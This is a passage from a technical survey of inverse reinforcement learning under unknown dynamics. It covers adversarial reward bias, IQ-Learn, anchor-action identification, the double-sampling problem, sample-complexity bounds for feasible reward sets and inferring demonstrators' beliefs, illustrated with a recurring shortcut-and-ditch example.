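Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent without demonstrations on Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to stay upright. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent received the same reward at every step. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning.

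The same reward is harmful on tasks that the agent should finish quickly. Suppose the demonstrator goes straight through three states, such as home, the bus stop and the office, while the learner walks back home from the bus stop once before catching the bus. With an ideal discriminator, the reward is 0.69 for walking to the bus stop, 1.10 for taking the bus and 0 for walking home. At γ = 0.99, the direct trip earns 1.78 and the trip with the detour earns 2.44, so the learner has no incentive to drop the detour.

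The alternative reward log D is always negative and has the opposite effect, since an agent can avoid further negative rewards by ending the episode early, for example by falling over. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily identifies the learner's state-action pairs, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by adding a state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and by letting the discriminator learn a reward for it. The agent collects this reward forever, so at γ = 0.99 its discounted total is 99 times the reward for one step. In simulated tasks where people used a virtual-reality controller to show a robot arm how to reach and push blocks, the corrected method learned quickly, while GAIL's reward without the correction failed completely, even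 with 600 demonstrations.

Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on tasks of fixed length, where the problem can't arise. Half-Cheetah episodes have a fixed length, so GAIL's score there must come from the demonstrations. Humanoid episodes end when the robot falls, so some of GAIL's success there may come from the reward's sign. Running the same algorithm with a constant reward would show how much.

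## Can the reward be read off a value function without a model?

Adversarial training needs many fresh trials, but another family of methods can work from logged data. These methods learn a Q-function from the demonstrations and calculate the reward from it. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s').

The soft value V(s) is log Σ exp Q(s,a), so Q is the only function to learn. The transition model T appears once, in an average over next states. If the data include the state that followed each action, those states are samples from T, and the learner can try to use them in place of the average.

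### The log of the policy as a reward

In soft value iteration, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so the demonstrator's choices reveal the differences between the Q-values in a state but not their level. The Hotz–Miller estimator also starts from these differences. The driver's two roads differ in Q-value by 1.39, but their Q-values could be 1 and −0.39 or 101 and 99.61.

The simplest way to supply the level is to set V to zero everywhere. Then Q equals log π, and so does the reward:

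r(s,a) = log π(a|s).

This is consistent, because exp(log π) sums to 1 over the actions and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Log π is the soft advantage that AIRL learns when nothing separates the reward from the shaping. Its values are −0.22 for the long road, −1.61 for the shortcut, and 0 for the goal and the ditch. The resulting policy matches the driver's exactly.

The same check works for any transition model, so this reward predicts the same choices even when the transition probabilities change. This makes it equivalent to behavioural cloning and useless under other dynamics.

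Under the original dynamics, log π is more useful. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that using it as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. Always taking the long road is worth 1 under the driver's true reward and −0.22 under log π. Always taking the shortcut is worth −0.39 under the true reward and −1.61 under log π. Replacing the true reward with log π lowers both values by 1.22, the soft value of the fork, so the difference between the two policies is still 1.39.

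An analyst who doesn't know a doctor's exact reward can therefore still calculate how much the doctor would lose, by the doctor's own standards, from following a fixed treatment rule. The result also covers a doctor who adapts after a hospital withdraws a drug. In both cases the transition model and the discount factor must stay the same.

### Supplying the missing level

To single out one reward, the learner needs outside information about every state. Economists usually assume an anchor action, one whose reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of serialised fiction, in which the anchor is giving up on the story. Lee, Sudhir and Wang plausibly assume that a reader who quits gets zero reward from then on.

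Van der Laan and colleagues allow a more general condition. The analyst picks a reference policy ν and supplies its average reward g(s) in each state. An anchor action is the case where ν always picks that action. The reward is then

r(s,a) = g(s) + q(s,a) − Σ ν(a'|s) q(s,a'),

where q is the ordinary Q-function of ν when the reward is log π − g. Calculating q means evaluating one fixed policy, so there is no planning problem to solve.

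A wrong anchor produces a wrong reward that still fits the driver's behavior perfectly. The driver has no choices to make in the ditch, so the analyst has to supply the ditch's reward, which the earlier methods were trying to infer. Suppose the analyst sets it to zero, along with the reward for driving on the long road, and gives the goal a reward of 1. The formula then assigns −0.89 to driving on the shortcut, as if the driver disliked the shortcut itself and not the ditch. If repairs cut the chance of the ditch to 10 percent, this reward predicts that he will take the shortcut on 27 percent of trips instead of the correct 43 percent.

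### IQ-Learn

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from maximum causal entropy IRL written as a contest between a reward and a policy:

max over r, min over π: E_E[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r).

The averages and the causal entropy H are the same as in GAIL's objective, and ψ penalises extreme rewards. Solving this directly requires a round of reinforcement learning for each reward.

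They remove that inner loop by searching over Q-functions instead of rewards. For a fixed policy, the rearranged Bellman equation pairs every Q with exactly one reward, so the change of variables loses nothing. It brings two simplifications. The best policy for a given Q is already known, because it is proportional to exp Q. And that policy's expected reward plus its entropy is just the soft value of the starting state. What remains is a single objective:

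maximise E_E[φ(Q(s,a) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'))] − (1−γ) E[V(s₀)].

The expression inside φ is the reward implied by Q. The function φ comes from the penalty, and most of the experiments use φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), where a larger α means a weaker penalty. The first term of the objective raises the implied reward of what the demonstrator did, and the second lowers the value of the starting state, which also depends on the actions the demonstrator rejected. The objective is concave in Q, so a table of Q-values has no poor local optima, though a neural network may.

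With continuous actions, the learner can't compute the log-sum-exp exactly, so it trains a second network as the policy. Garg and colleagues say the method adds about 15 lines of code to standard reinforcement learning software.

In practice, training on the starting states alone led to overfitting. Garg and colleagues therefore replace the last term with the average of V(s) − γV(s') over recorded transitions, which has the same expected value for transitions from any one policy. The online version takes half of these transitions from the demonstrations and half from the learner's own trials. The offline version uses only the demonstrations, and most of the terms cancel:

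maximise E_E[log π(a|s)] − E_E[r(s,a)²]/(4α).

The first term is behavioural cloning. Offline, the dynamics therefore matter only through the penalty, which selects the smallest of the rewards that fit. In the shortcut example, with a weak penalty and the correct odds, the selected reward is −0.77 for driving on the shortcut, −0.77 for the ditch, 0.19 for the long road and 0.09 for the goal. Dividing the negative reward equally between the shortcut and the ditch keeps the squared rewards small, but is unrelated to what the driver dislikes.

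### What IQ-Learn achieved

The table gives scores on simulated robots from a single demonstration, with trials allowed. Discriminator-Actor-Critic is the buffered adversarial method of Kostrikov and colleagues.

| Robot | GAIL | Discriminator-Actor-Critic | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
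| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

In 2021 these were the best results available. IQ-Learn also reached expert level on the video game Space Invaders and came close on two others, with 20 demonstrations and about 300,000 steps of play. A robot taking ten actions a second would need a little over eight hours for that many steps, and about a month for GAIL's 25 million. Offline, IQ-Learn matched the expert with one demonstration on Acrobot, a small task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. In later offline tests by Yue and colleagues, it fell well short of the expert on all four larger robots.

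There is less evidence about the reward itself. On Hopper, the recovered rewards correlated at 0.99 with the true ones, but the test used the same robot and physics as training. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics, so they can't simply be transferred to another environment.

In 2012 and 2013, Klein and colleagues proposed classification-based IRL methods that need no transition model. Herman and colleagues object that when model-free methods of this period can't collect more data, they either ignore states and actions missing from the demonstrations or use heuristics that generalise wrongly.

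### One next state is not an average

IQ-Learn's penalty squares an expression that contains the average value of the next state. Logged data usually contains only one next state for each state and action, and replacing the average with that state's value, V(s'), changes what the square measures.

In the shortcut example, the true Q-value of the shortcut is −0.39, and the next value is 1 or −1.77 with equal chance. The reward r for the move is zero, so the one-sample error, r + γV(s') − Q(s,a), is either +1.39 or −1.39. The error averages zero, as it should, but its square is always 1.92. More data don't reduce the squared error, because it comes from the randomness of the outcome.

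This excess is harmful because, unlike a constant, it depends on the values being learned. Suppose the learner takes the shortcut's value of −0.39 from the driver's choices, knows that the goal is worth 1, and chooses the ditch value that minimises the squared error. Trips that reach the goal contribute the same amount whatever the ditch is worth. Trips that end in the ditch contribute nothing if the ditch is worth −0.39, which brings the average squared error down to 0.96. The learner therefore infers −0.39 instead of −1.77, the same answer it would reach if the shortcut always ended in the ditch.

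Rawat and Rust give the general formula:

mean squared one-sample error = mean squared Bellman error + γ² × variance of the next value.

The learner is meant to minimise the Bellman error, which is the error that remains after averaging over next states. At the true ditch value, the Bellman error term is 0 and the term for the spread of outcomes is 1.92. At a ditch value of −0.39, both terms are 0.48. The learner violates the Bellman equation because making the outcomes look more alike reduces the second term by more than the violation adds to the first.

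With a simulator, the learner could draw two independent next states and multiply their errors instead of squaring one. At the true values, the product is +1.92 half the time and −1.92 the other half, so it averages to zero. The need for two samples gives the "double-sampling problem" its name. Hospital records contain only one outcome per patient per day, so the learner cannot draw a second.

### Three repairs

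Reinforcement learning has the same problem, and Rawat and Rust describe three ways round it.

The first trains a second function to predict the next value from the state and action. The learner subtracts this function's squared error, which estimates the variance. In the example, the second function predicts −0.39 when the ditch is worth −1.77, and the corrected error is 1.92 − 1.92 = 0. When the ditch is worth −0.39, the corrected error is 0.96 − 0.48 = 0.48, so the true value now has the lower error. The optimisation is harder, because one function is trained to lower the objective and the other to raise it.

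Another fix computes the next values from an older copy of the Q-function, called the target, which the learner updates only occasionally. Between updates the next values are fixed, so the learner can't lower the error by making them more alike. Deep Q-learning uses this method. But each round builds on the last, so errors can grow. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model*, quote a warning that methods of this kind can diverge even with infinite data and perfect optimisation.

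The third repair replaces squared errors with moment conditions, which require the one-sample errors to average to zero after multiplication by each feature of the Q-function. Positive and negative errors can then cancel, as +1.39 and −1.39 do. If Q is a weighted sum of features, the least-squares formula that Tossou and Dimitrakakis used gives the solution. If the true Q is not such a sum, the method satisfies the Bellman equation only as far as the features allow.

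These repairs assume a known reward, which IRL does not have. According to Rawat and Rust, Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) instead use the features of a linear reward. They replace the estimated transition model in the Hotz–Miller estimator with either the moment conditions or the slowly changing target. They then adjust the likelihood so that small errors in this stage hardly affect the reward weights. An analyst who knows the correct formula for T, apart from a few parameters, will still get more precise estimates by using it.

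### Likelihood plus Bellman error

Kang and colleagues use an anchor action together with the first repair. They look for the Q-function that minimises

E_E[−log π(a|s) + 1(a is the anchor) × (r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s') − Q(s,a))²].

The first term makes the demonstrator's choices probable, which fixes the differences between Q-values. The second term is the squared Bellman error, which applies only when the demonstrator takes the anchor action, because no other action's reward is known. In the shortcut example, the demonstrator's choices imply that the two roads' Q-values differ by 1.39. If the long road is the anchor, has zero reward and leads to a goal worth 1, its Q-value is 1, so the shortcut's is −0.39.

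One network represents Q, and a second predicts the next value. The algorithm improves them alternately, then computes the reward for every action by subtracting γ times the predicted next value from Q. It does not estimate T or do any planning.

Kang and colleagues prove that the exact minimum of the objective gives the true Q and reward in every state the demonstrator can reach, if the demonstrator follows the soft Bellman equations and the anchor rewards are right. They also show that the objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which gradient descent can settle only at a global minimum. The statistical error shrinks as 1/√N with N samples, so halving it takes four times the data. The optimisation error shrinks as T^(−1/4) with T iterations, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. Rawat and Rust report faster rates of 1/N and 1/T for the same method.

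Some anchors are less practical than others, despite the guarantee. If the demonstrator seldom takes the anchor action, few records contribute to the second term, so the level of Q is poorly determined.

The method matched or outperformed the alternatives on simulated data from both Rust's bus-engine problem and a version of it with a very large state space. The simulations satisfy the method's assumptions by design, so they test the optimisation but not whether real people behave as the method assumes or whether an analyst can find a trustworthy anchor.

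Kang and colleagues also object that IQ-Learn's Q-function may not satisfy the Bellman equation and so can't yield a valid reward. But any Q-function satisfies the equation for the reward calculated from it, so a reward can always be calculated. The difficulty is that many Q-functions fit the choices, and IQ-Learn has no known reward with which to identify the right one. This doesn't matter for someone who only wants to imitate, and Kang and colleagues recommend plain behavioural cloning for that purpose because it minimises only the first term.

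Their reward can be used to answer some questions without a transition model. For example, to predict the effect of a coupon, an analyst adds its value to the inferred reward and runs an offline reinforcement learning method on the recorded transitions. But the analyst has to estimate T to predict the effect of a change in the dynamics.

### How sure is the estimate?

A network trained to predict choices is usually a little biased, because the techniques that prevent overfitting pull its predictions towards the average. The bias carries over to anything calculated from log π, and ordinary confidence intervals don't account for it. Van der Laan and colleagues correct for it with a statistical method called debiased machine learning.

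Suppose a network puts the driver's probability of taking the shortcut at 25 percent instead of 20. The estimated gap between the roads is then log 3, or 1.10, when it should be 1.39. The correction gives each recorded choice a weight of one divided by its predicted probability, positive for the long road and negative for the shortcut. It averages the weights over separate data and subtracts the average that the network predicts:

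0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 4 − 0 = 0.27.

Adding this to 1.10 gives 1.37, which reduces the error from 0.29 to 0.02. The correction works because the remaining error depends on squares and products of the original errors. When a policy's value depends on several steps, the estimator adds a second correction, which compares what happened after each action with what the learner predicted.

As the number of trajectories grows, this gives valid confidence intervals, and no regular estimator can be more precise under the same assumptions. The theory requires a known discount factor and a demonstrator who takes every action in every state with a probability above some fixed minimum. A driver who takes the shortcut on 0.4 percent of trips technically meets the second condition, but each shortcut then has a weight of about 250, so a few of them can determine the estimate.

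The learner can often fit each policy's value directly to recorded transitions, without the transition model T. Those transitions must still come from the dynamics under which the learner compares the policies.

### Whose transition model do the data contain?

Using observed next states also assumes that the demonstrator knew the true transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that model-free IRL implicitly makes this assumption, called rational expectations. If the driver wrongly thinks the shortcut fails only 10 percent of the time, his choices imply a ditch reward of −12.9, but a learner that averages over the recorded outcomes will infer −1.77, however many trips it has. If his mistaken belief were known, it could be built into an explicit transition model, but the methods in this section have no such model and take the odds from the data.

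## How much data does an unknown transition model cost?

The methods described so far for an unknown transition model T all rely on samples from it. Learning theorists have worked out how many samples are enough, and the number depends on the learner's access to the dynamics. With logged data alone, there may be no sufficient number.

### The feasible reward set

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so even unlimited data wouldn't single out the true one. Theorists therefore ask the learner to estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. They usually assume the demonstrator always takes a best action, so the driver in this section always takes the long road.

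Suppose the long road also costs him 0.5 in petrol. The long road is then worth 0.5, while the shortcut, which fails half the time, is worth 0.5 + 0.5r. Taking the long road is optimal if the ditch reward r is at most 0. If r is the only unknown and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the feasible set runs from −1 to 0.

When every reward is unknown, there is a general formula, which Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use for problems with a fixed number of steps H:

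r(s,a) = V(s) − Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s') − A(s,a) × 1(the demonstrator never takes a in s).

Here V can be any function of the state, and A, which measures how much worse the rejected actions are, can be any function that is never negative. Both can change from step to step, and V is zero after the last step. The feasible rewards are exactly those given by some choice of V and A.

Metelli and colleagues compare the estimated set with the true one using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and step. If a learner estimates that the shortcut fails 40 percent of the time, it concludes that r is at most −0.25. The true set contains r = 0, and the nearest value in the estimated set is −0.25, so the error is 0.25. An algorithm has accuracy ε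 if the Hausdorff distance is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

### How an error in T moves the set

The formula shows how far the set can move. If the learner keeps V and A but replaces T with an estimate, the reward changes only by the error in the average next value. Later values can be as large as the number of steps left, so an early error matters most. Metelli and colleagues prove that

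distance between the sets ≤ 2ρ/(1 + ρ).

ρ is the largest value over all states, actions and steps of the L1 error in T, plus 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the demonstrator ever takes the action, all multiplied by the number of steps left. With 20 steps, an L1 error of 0.01 and no misjudged actions, ρ is 0.2 and the bound on the distance is 0.33. Misjudging a single action at the first step raises the bound to 1.9, close to the largest possible distance of 2.

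This continuity depends on allowing every reward function. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure −1, and a demonstrator always picks a road that succeeds 51 percent of the time over one that succeeds 50 percent. The learner estimates 49 percent for the first road. If rewards can depend on actions, a bonus of 0.02 for taking that road explains the choice. If rewards can depend only on states, the learner has to conclude that the demonstrator likes failure at least as much as success. The closest such reward to the true one gives both outcomes 0, which is a distance of 1 away. This distance stays the same however small the error in T is, as long as the error reverses the order of the two roads.

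Metelli and colleagues give this kind of example for state-only rewards, and others for rewards that can't change over time and for rewards that must separate the best action from the rest by a fixed margin. AIRL restricts its reward to states so that the reward will transfer, but in problems like this one, this restriction makes the feasible set very sensitive to errors in T.

### With a simulator

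*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, by Metelli, Ramponi and others, was the first paper to analyse how many samples the feasible set requires, according to *Reward Compatibility* (2025). It appeared in 2021. As Metelli and colleagues report, sampling every state and action equally often in a simulator needs on the order of

γ²SA / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

samples, for S states, A actions and discount factor γ. Here ε is an error in the optimal Q-values. With 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.9 and ε equal to a tenth of the largest possible return, this is about four million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The criterion compares the two sets through one chosen reward at a time, which is easier than getting the whole set right.

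The 2023 paper requires accuracy over the whole set and proves that no algorithm can do without a certain amount of data. If T is the same at every step, some problem requires an average of at least

(1/512) × (H²SA/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

samples, even when the demonstrator's policy is known. The theorem assumes at least nine states, two actions and 12 steps, and δ of at most 1/32. With 100 states, five actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the minimum is about 870,000 samples.

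When the number of states S is large, the bound grows as S². In the hard problems behind this result, each action can lead to many next states with slightly different probabilities. A planner with one known reward needs only the average value of the next state under that reward, but a learner estimating the feasible set needs this average for every possible value function V, so it has to learn the whole distribution over next states.

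Metelli and colleagues show that uniform sampling matches their lower bound "up to logarithmic factors", but the constants are far apart. In the same example, their guarantee for uniform sampling requires about 190 billion samples, roughly 220,000 times the minimum. The two bounds grow at nearly the same rate, but they are too far apart for an engineer to work out how many samples to collect.

### With episodes

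Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not assume a simulator. Their learner has to travel to a state before it can sample there, and the demonstrator recommends an action in each state the learner reaches. In their example, four paths lead to different objects, including a treasure and a carrot. A person might prefer the treasure but recommend the path to the carrot because the treasure is hard to reach. The learner has to explore the paths to find out how hard each object is to reach.

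Their algorithm, AceIRL, keeps a confidence width C(s,a) that shrinks as it collects more samples of an action. It then computes how much uncertainty a policy could run into from each state onwards:

E(s,a) = C(s,a) + Σ T̂(s'|s,a) max E(s',a'),

capped at the largest possible return. This is an ordinary planning equation with uncertainty in place of reward, so standard software can find the policy that explores best. The learner follows that policy for some episodes, updates its estimates, and stops when four times the largest E at the start is at most ε. The full version makes two changes. It chooses the policy that should leave the least uncertainty after the next round, and it ignores policies that are already clearly bad.

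Both versions need at most on the order of

H⁵R²SA/ε²

samples, where R is the largest reward and ε is a loss in return. With the same 100 states, five actions and 20 steps, R = 1 and ε = 2 (a tenth of the largest return), this is about 400 million, again without constants and logarithms. The full version has a better bound when the demonstrator's second-best action is clearly worse than the best.

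The bound is the same as the one Lindner and colleagues prove for uniform sampling with a simulator, but methods with the same upper bound can need different numbers of samples. The table gives the average number of samples needed to bring normalised regret below 0.4, where 0 is the best policy and 1 the worst. The exploring methods updated their policy every 50 episodes.

| Environment | Simulator, uniform sampling | Simulator, 2021 method (adapted) | Random exploration | AceIRL, simple version | AceIRL, full version |
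|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 1,560 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 1,120 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |

Without a simulator, the full version needed at least five times as many samples. In a small gridworld and randomly generated problems, it did about as well as random exploration, presumably because every state was easy to reach. The more recent *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) also lets the learner choose the dynamics under which it observes the demonstrator.

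### Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning

Lindner and colleagues score the policy that is optimal for the learned reward in the learned transition model, so errors in the reward and the model can cancel, as they did for the learner with the wrong odds on the shortcut. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, object to this measure. They construct pairs of problems that it does not distinguish even though the reward sets are far apart.

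Zhao and colleagues instead compare the values that two rewards give to the states a policy visits under the true dynamics. Their data are logged episodes in which the demonstrator has also marked what he would have done. A specialist might do this for hospital records of patients treated by other doctors. Their algorithm counts transitions, computes rewards from the formula for the feasible set, and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rarely seen actions. It needs on the order of

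H⁴ S C* log N / ε²

episodes, plus a term that matters less when ε is small. C* measures coverage. It averages, over states and steps, how much more often the policy under evaluation takes each action than the policy that produced the data. If the data contain everything that policy does, but half as often, C* is about 2. If they leave something out, C* is infinite and the theorem says nothing. N is roughly the number of different value functions the learner considers, and log N is at most about S, up to logarithms.

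Apart from log N, this is close to the number of episodes that ordinary reinforcement learning needs when it learns from logged data. IRL can therefore need up to S times as many, because its estimate has to work for every feasible reward at once. With 100 states, 20 steps, C* = 1 and ε = 2, the formula gives about 400 million episodes. Limiting the learner to 1,000 candidate rewards cuts this to about 28 million. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound for the unrestricted problem gives about 50,000 with five actions, again ignoring constants.

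The penalty keeps the estimated reward from exceeding the true reward anywhere. Because the values along the demonstrator's path are also accurate, a policy optimised for the estimated reward is guaranteed to lose at most ε under the true reward.

Zhao and colleagues also have a theorem for learners that can explore, but it covers only ε ≤ H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 10⁻²⁸ in the same example. It describes how the amount of data needed grows at extreme accuracy and gives no usable number for a learner that would accept an error of 0.1.

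### With logged data only

If the data don't include an action, the learner can't compare its value with that of the demonstrator's choice. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove that the feasible set is then not learnable, even from infinitely many trajectories. They use a relaxed definition of the set, which requires the demonstrator to be optimal only in states he can reach. The learner therefore doesn't need to know what he would do elsewhere, but it still has to know where the rejected actions lead.

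They therefore replace the feasible set with two sets that can be learned:

- The inner set contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal under every transition model that agrees with the data.
- The outer set contains the rewards that do so under at least one such model.

The true feasible set lies between the inner and outer sets. Suppose the driver has never taken the shortcut, so it could fail with any probability. If it always succeeded, it would be worth 1, and taking the long road, worth 0.5, would be a mistake whatever the value of r, so the inner set is empty. If it always failed, any r up to 0.5 would explain his choice, so the outer set runs from −1 to 0.5. The true set runs from −1 to 0, and more trips on the long road won't narrow the gap between the inner and outer sets.

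Lazzati and colleagues show that this happens whenever the data come only from a deterministic demonstrator. Under every reward in the inner set, his action earns at least as much immediately as any alternative. The data don't rule out that the alternative leads to exactly the same place, in which case he would have no reason to accept less now. A learner that accepts only conclusions it can be certain of can therefore never infer that he gave up immediate reward for a later benefit. Lazzati and colleagues say this makes IRL closer to behavioural cloning. To infer such a sacrifice, the learner needs information about the rejected action. Once it knows that the shortcut fails half the time, for example, it can be certain that an r of 0 or below explains the choice.

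A second dataset from someone who tries other actions can supply this information. Their algorithm IRLO learns both sets from on the order of

H³Z log(1/δ)(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²

such trajectories, plus enough to see every combination that the second policy can produce. Z is the number of those combinations of state, action and step. With 100 states, five actions, 20 steps, full coverage, δ = 0.01 and ε at a tenth of its largest possible value, this is about 2.4 billion trajectories. The demonstrator has to provide far fewer. If the rarest state he visits at any step has a probability of 0.1 percent, about 4,600 demonstrations are enough to see them all.

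Another version, PIRLO, allows for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. It is deliberately cautious, like the uncertainty penalties used with learned world models, but it applies that caution to the sets, shrinking the inner set and enlarging the outer one until the true feasible set lies between them with high probability. An analyst can then sort candidate rewards into those that fit, those that don't, and those that can't be classified from the data. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on highway driving data. The guarantee adds a term that grows with H⁶.

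### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Demonstrators who sometimes choose badly can help with coverage because they try actions an expert would avoid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator a declared limit on how far he falls short of the best return. A reward stays in the set of candidate rewards if every demonstrator is within his limit under it. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and is certain to shrink it if he spends enough time on new states and actions and has a low enough limit.

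They also prove that the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if no demonstrator is near-optimal. This requires demonstrators whose known shortfalls rule out the wrong rewards. The declared limits must be right, because a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. The theorems also assume the dynamics and each demonstrator's visitation frequencies are known exactly, so they don't establish how much more data would be needed if the transition model were unknown.

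### Which of these results matter in practice?

The sample counts are worst cases for problems small enough to write as a table. They would rule out learning for a seven-joint robot arm, whose grid has 10¹⁴ states. Yet the PR2 robot learned to place a dish from about 25 demonstrations and 90 trials of its own. The theorems still hold, because real dynamics are smoother than the hard cases in the proofs and the robot needed only one reward that worked near the demonstrated movements. Metelli and colleagues leave open how accuracy over the whole set of rewards relates to accuracy for a single reward chosen by a rule such as maximum entropy.

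The results on missing actions apply much more widely. They hold with unlimited data and any number of states, so more hospital records don't help if no doctor in them ever gave the drug. A learner can compensate for the missing data only by assuming something about the untried action, such as that it works like a similar one. Its conclusions about the doctors' preferences then depend partly on that assumption.

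### Planning again after every update

Many IRL algorithms also need samples for planning, because they look for a better policy each time the reward changes. Planning can take a lot of computation even when T is known. Rawat and Rust cite a worst-case result that the number of operations grows at least as fast as 1/((1−γ)ε) raised to the power 2m + n, for m continuous state variables and n continuous action variables. For a robot arm with 14 state variables and seven motor commands, the exponent is 35.

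When T is unknown, the learner must explore to find good behaviour. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with a tree in which the demonstrator goes left at every fork. The current reward gives +1 to the endpoint he reaches and, by mistake, to one other. The learner may have to search the whole tree to discover the mistake. With 20 forks along each path, the tree has about a million endpoints, and each reward update can move the mistake to a different one.

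Swamy and colleagues (2023) avoid this search in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* by starting the learner in states taken from the demonstrations. In the tree, the learner could compare two actions at the demonstrator's last fork, then move back one fork at a time, for a total of 20 comparisons. They prove that standard IRL can need a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the horizon, whereas their algorithms need only a polynomial number in each round.

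The drawback is that errors can compound, because a learner that practises only from the demonstrator's states may not know what to do after a slip. In a 100-step task with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip at each step, a learner that recovers at once spends an average of 0.1 steps off course, while one that never recovers spends about five. In the worst case, the loss grows with the square of the number of steps, as it can with behavioural cloning.

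Swamy and colleagues propose FILTER, which starts the learner from a mix of demonstrated states and ordinary starting states. They found it more efficient than standard IRL on simulated continuous-control tasks. Resetting the learner to a demonstrated state requires a simulator that an engineer can set to any such state, or a real system that someone can put there by hand, which isn't possible for a car in a high-speed skid.

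A learner without resets can still use the demonstrations to guide its exploration. *The Virtues of Pessimism* points out that the learner only has to do as well as policies that visit similar states to the demonstrator's, so it can ignore most of the tree. In one experiment, adding demonstrated transitions to the learner's replay buffer brought it to 90 percent of the demonstrator's performance on four simulated robots after 0.7 to 1.5 million steps. At ten actions a second, that takes 19 to 42 hours. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) also uses the demonstrator's next action to estimate the value of the states he visited, and reports faster learning. This requires demonstrations that include his actions, which video recordings usually leave out.

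## Which reward can be identified when the dynamics are uncertain or change?

Inverse reinforcement learning can involve three different transition models. The real model determines what happens after each action. The believed model is what the demonstrator expects to happen, and it determines the demonstrator's choices. The target model describes the setting where someone will use the inferred reward. More data make an estimated transition model more accurate, but they don't determine which of the three the learner needs.

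In the shortcut example, the shortcut might fail half the time while the driver thinks it fails a tenth of the time, and the council might be about to repair it. The learner needs the failure rate the driver believes to infer how much he dislikes the ditch, the true rate to work out how well his choices serve him, and the rate after the repairs to predict what he will do next year.

### Counting the unknowns

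Even when the learner knows the transition model and the discount factor, a policy contains fewer independent numbers than the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly what this leaves open. Pick any value V(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then has V as its soft value function and the observed policy as its solution:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s').

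Since any V will do, the policy contains no information about it, and one number per state stays free.

An unknown transition model leaves far more open, as the parameter count by Rawat and Rust showed. The shortcut example has only two unknowns, the ditch reward r and the chance q that the driver assigns to the ditch. His taking the shortcut on 20 percent of trips fixes only the product

q(1 − r) = log 4 = 1.39.

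Every belief about the odds therefore goes with its own ditch reward, however many trips the learner observes.

### Assuming that beliefs are right

Economists usually resolve this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the driver's beliefs match the odds in the recorded outcomes. The assumption is reasonable for someone like Harold Zurcher, who looked after the same bus engines for years. It is weaker for people who get little feedback, such as a driver who avoids a shortcut and so has few chances to find out that it has improved. Some mistaken beliefs also persist despite everyday experience. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites a classic study in which people's judgements about moving objects tended to ignore or underestimate inertia.

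### Inferring beliefs from known rewards

A learner can first estimate the demonstrator's beliefs if it can watch him on tasks whose rewards it already knows. Suppose that for one month a failed shortcut ends in a muddy field with a known reward of −1, and the driver takes the shortcut on 45 percent of trips. The long road is then worth 0.2 more to him than the shortcut. In the model, this difference is 2q, so he believes the shortcut fails 10 percent of the time. When the ditch is back and he takes the shortcut on 20 percent of trips, the learner can infer a reward of −12.9 for the ditch, whatever the shortcut's true failure rate is.

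Reddy and colleagues developed this approach for larger problems. Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, fits a separate Q-function for each task and one transition model shared by all of them. It minimises

−Σ log π(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ (soft Bellman error)².

The first sum runs over the actions people took. The second runs over all states, actions and tasks, and ρ sets how strictly each Q-function must agree with the shared transition model. When the states are continuous, the algorithm checks the Bellman error only at a random sample of states and actions.

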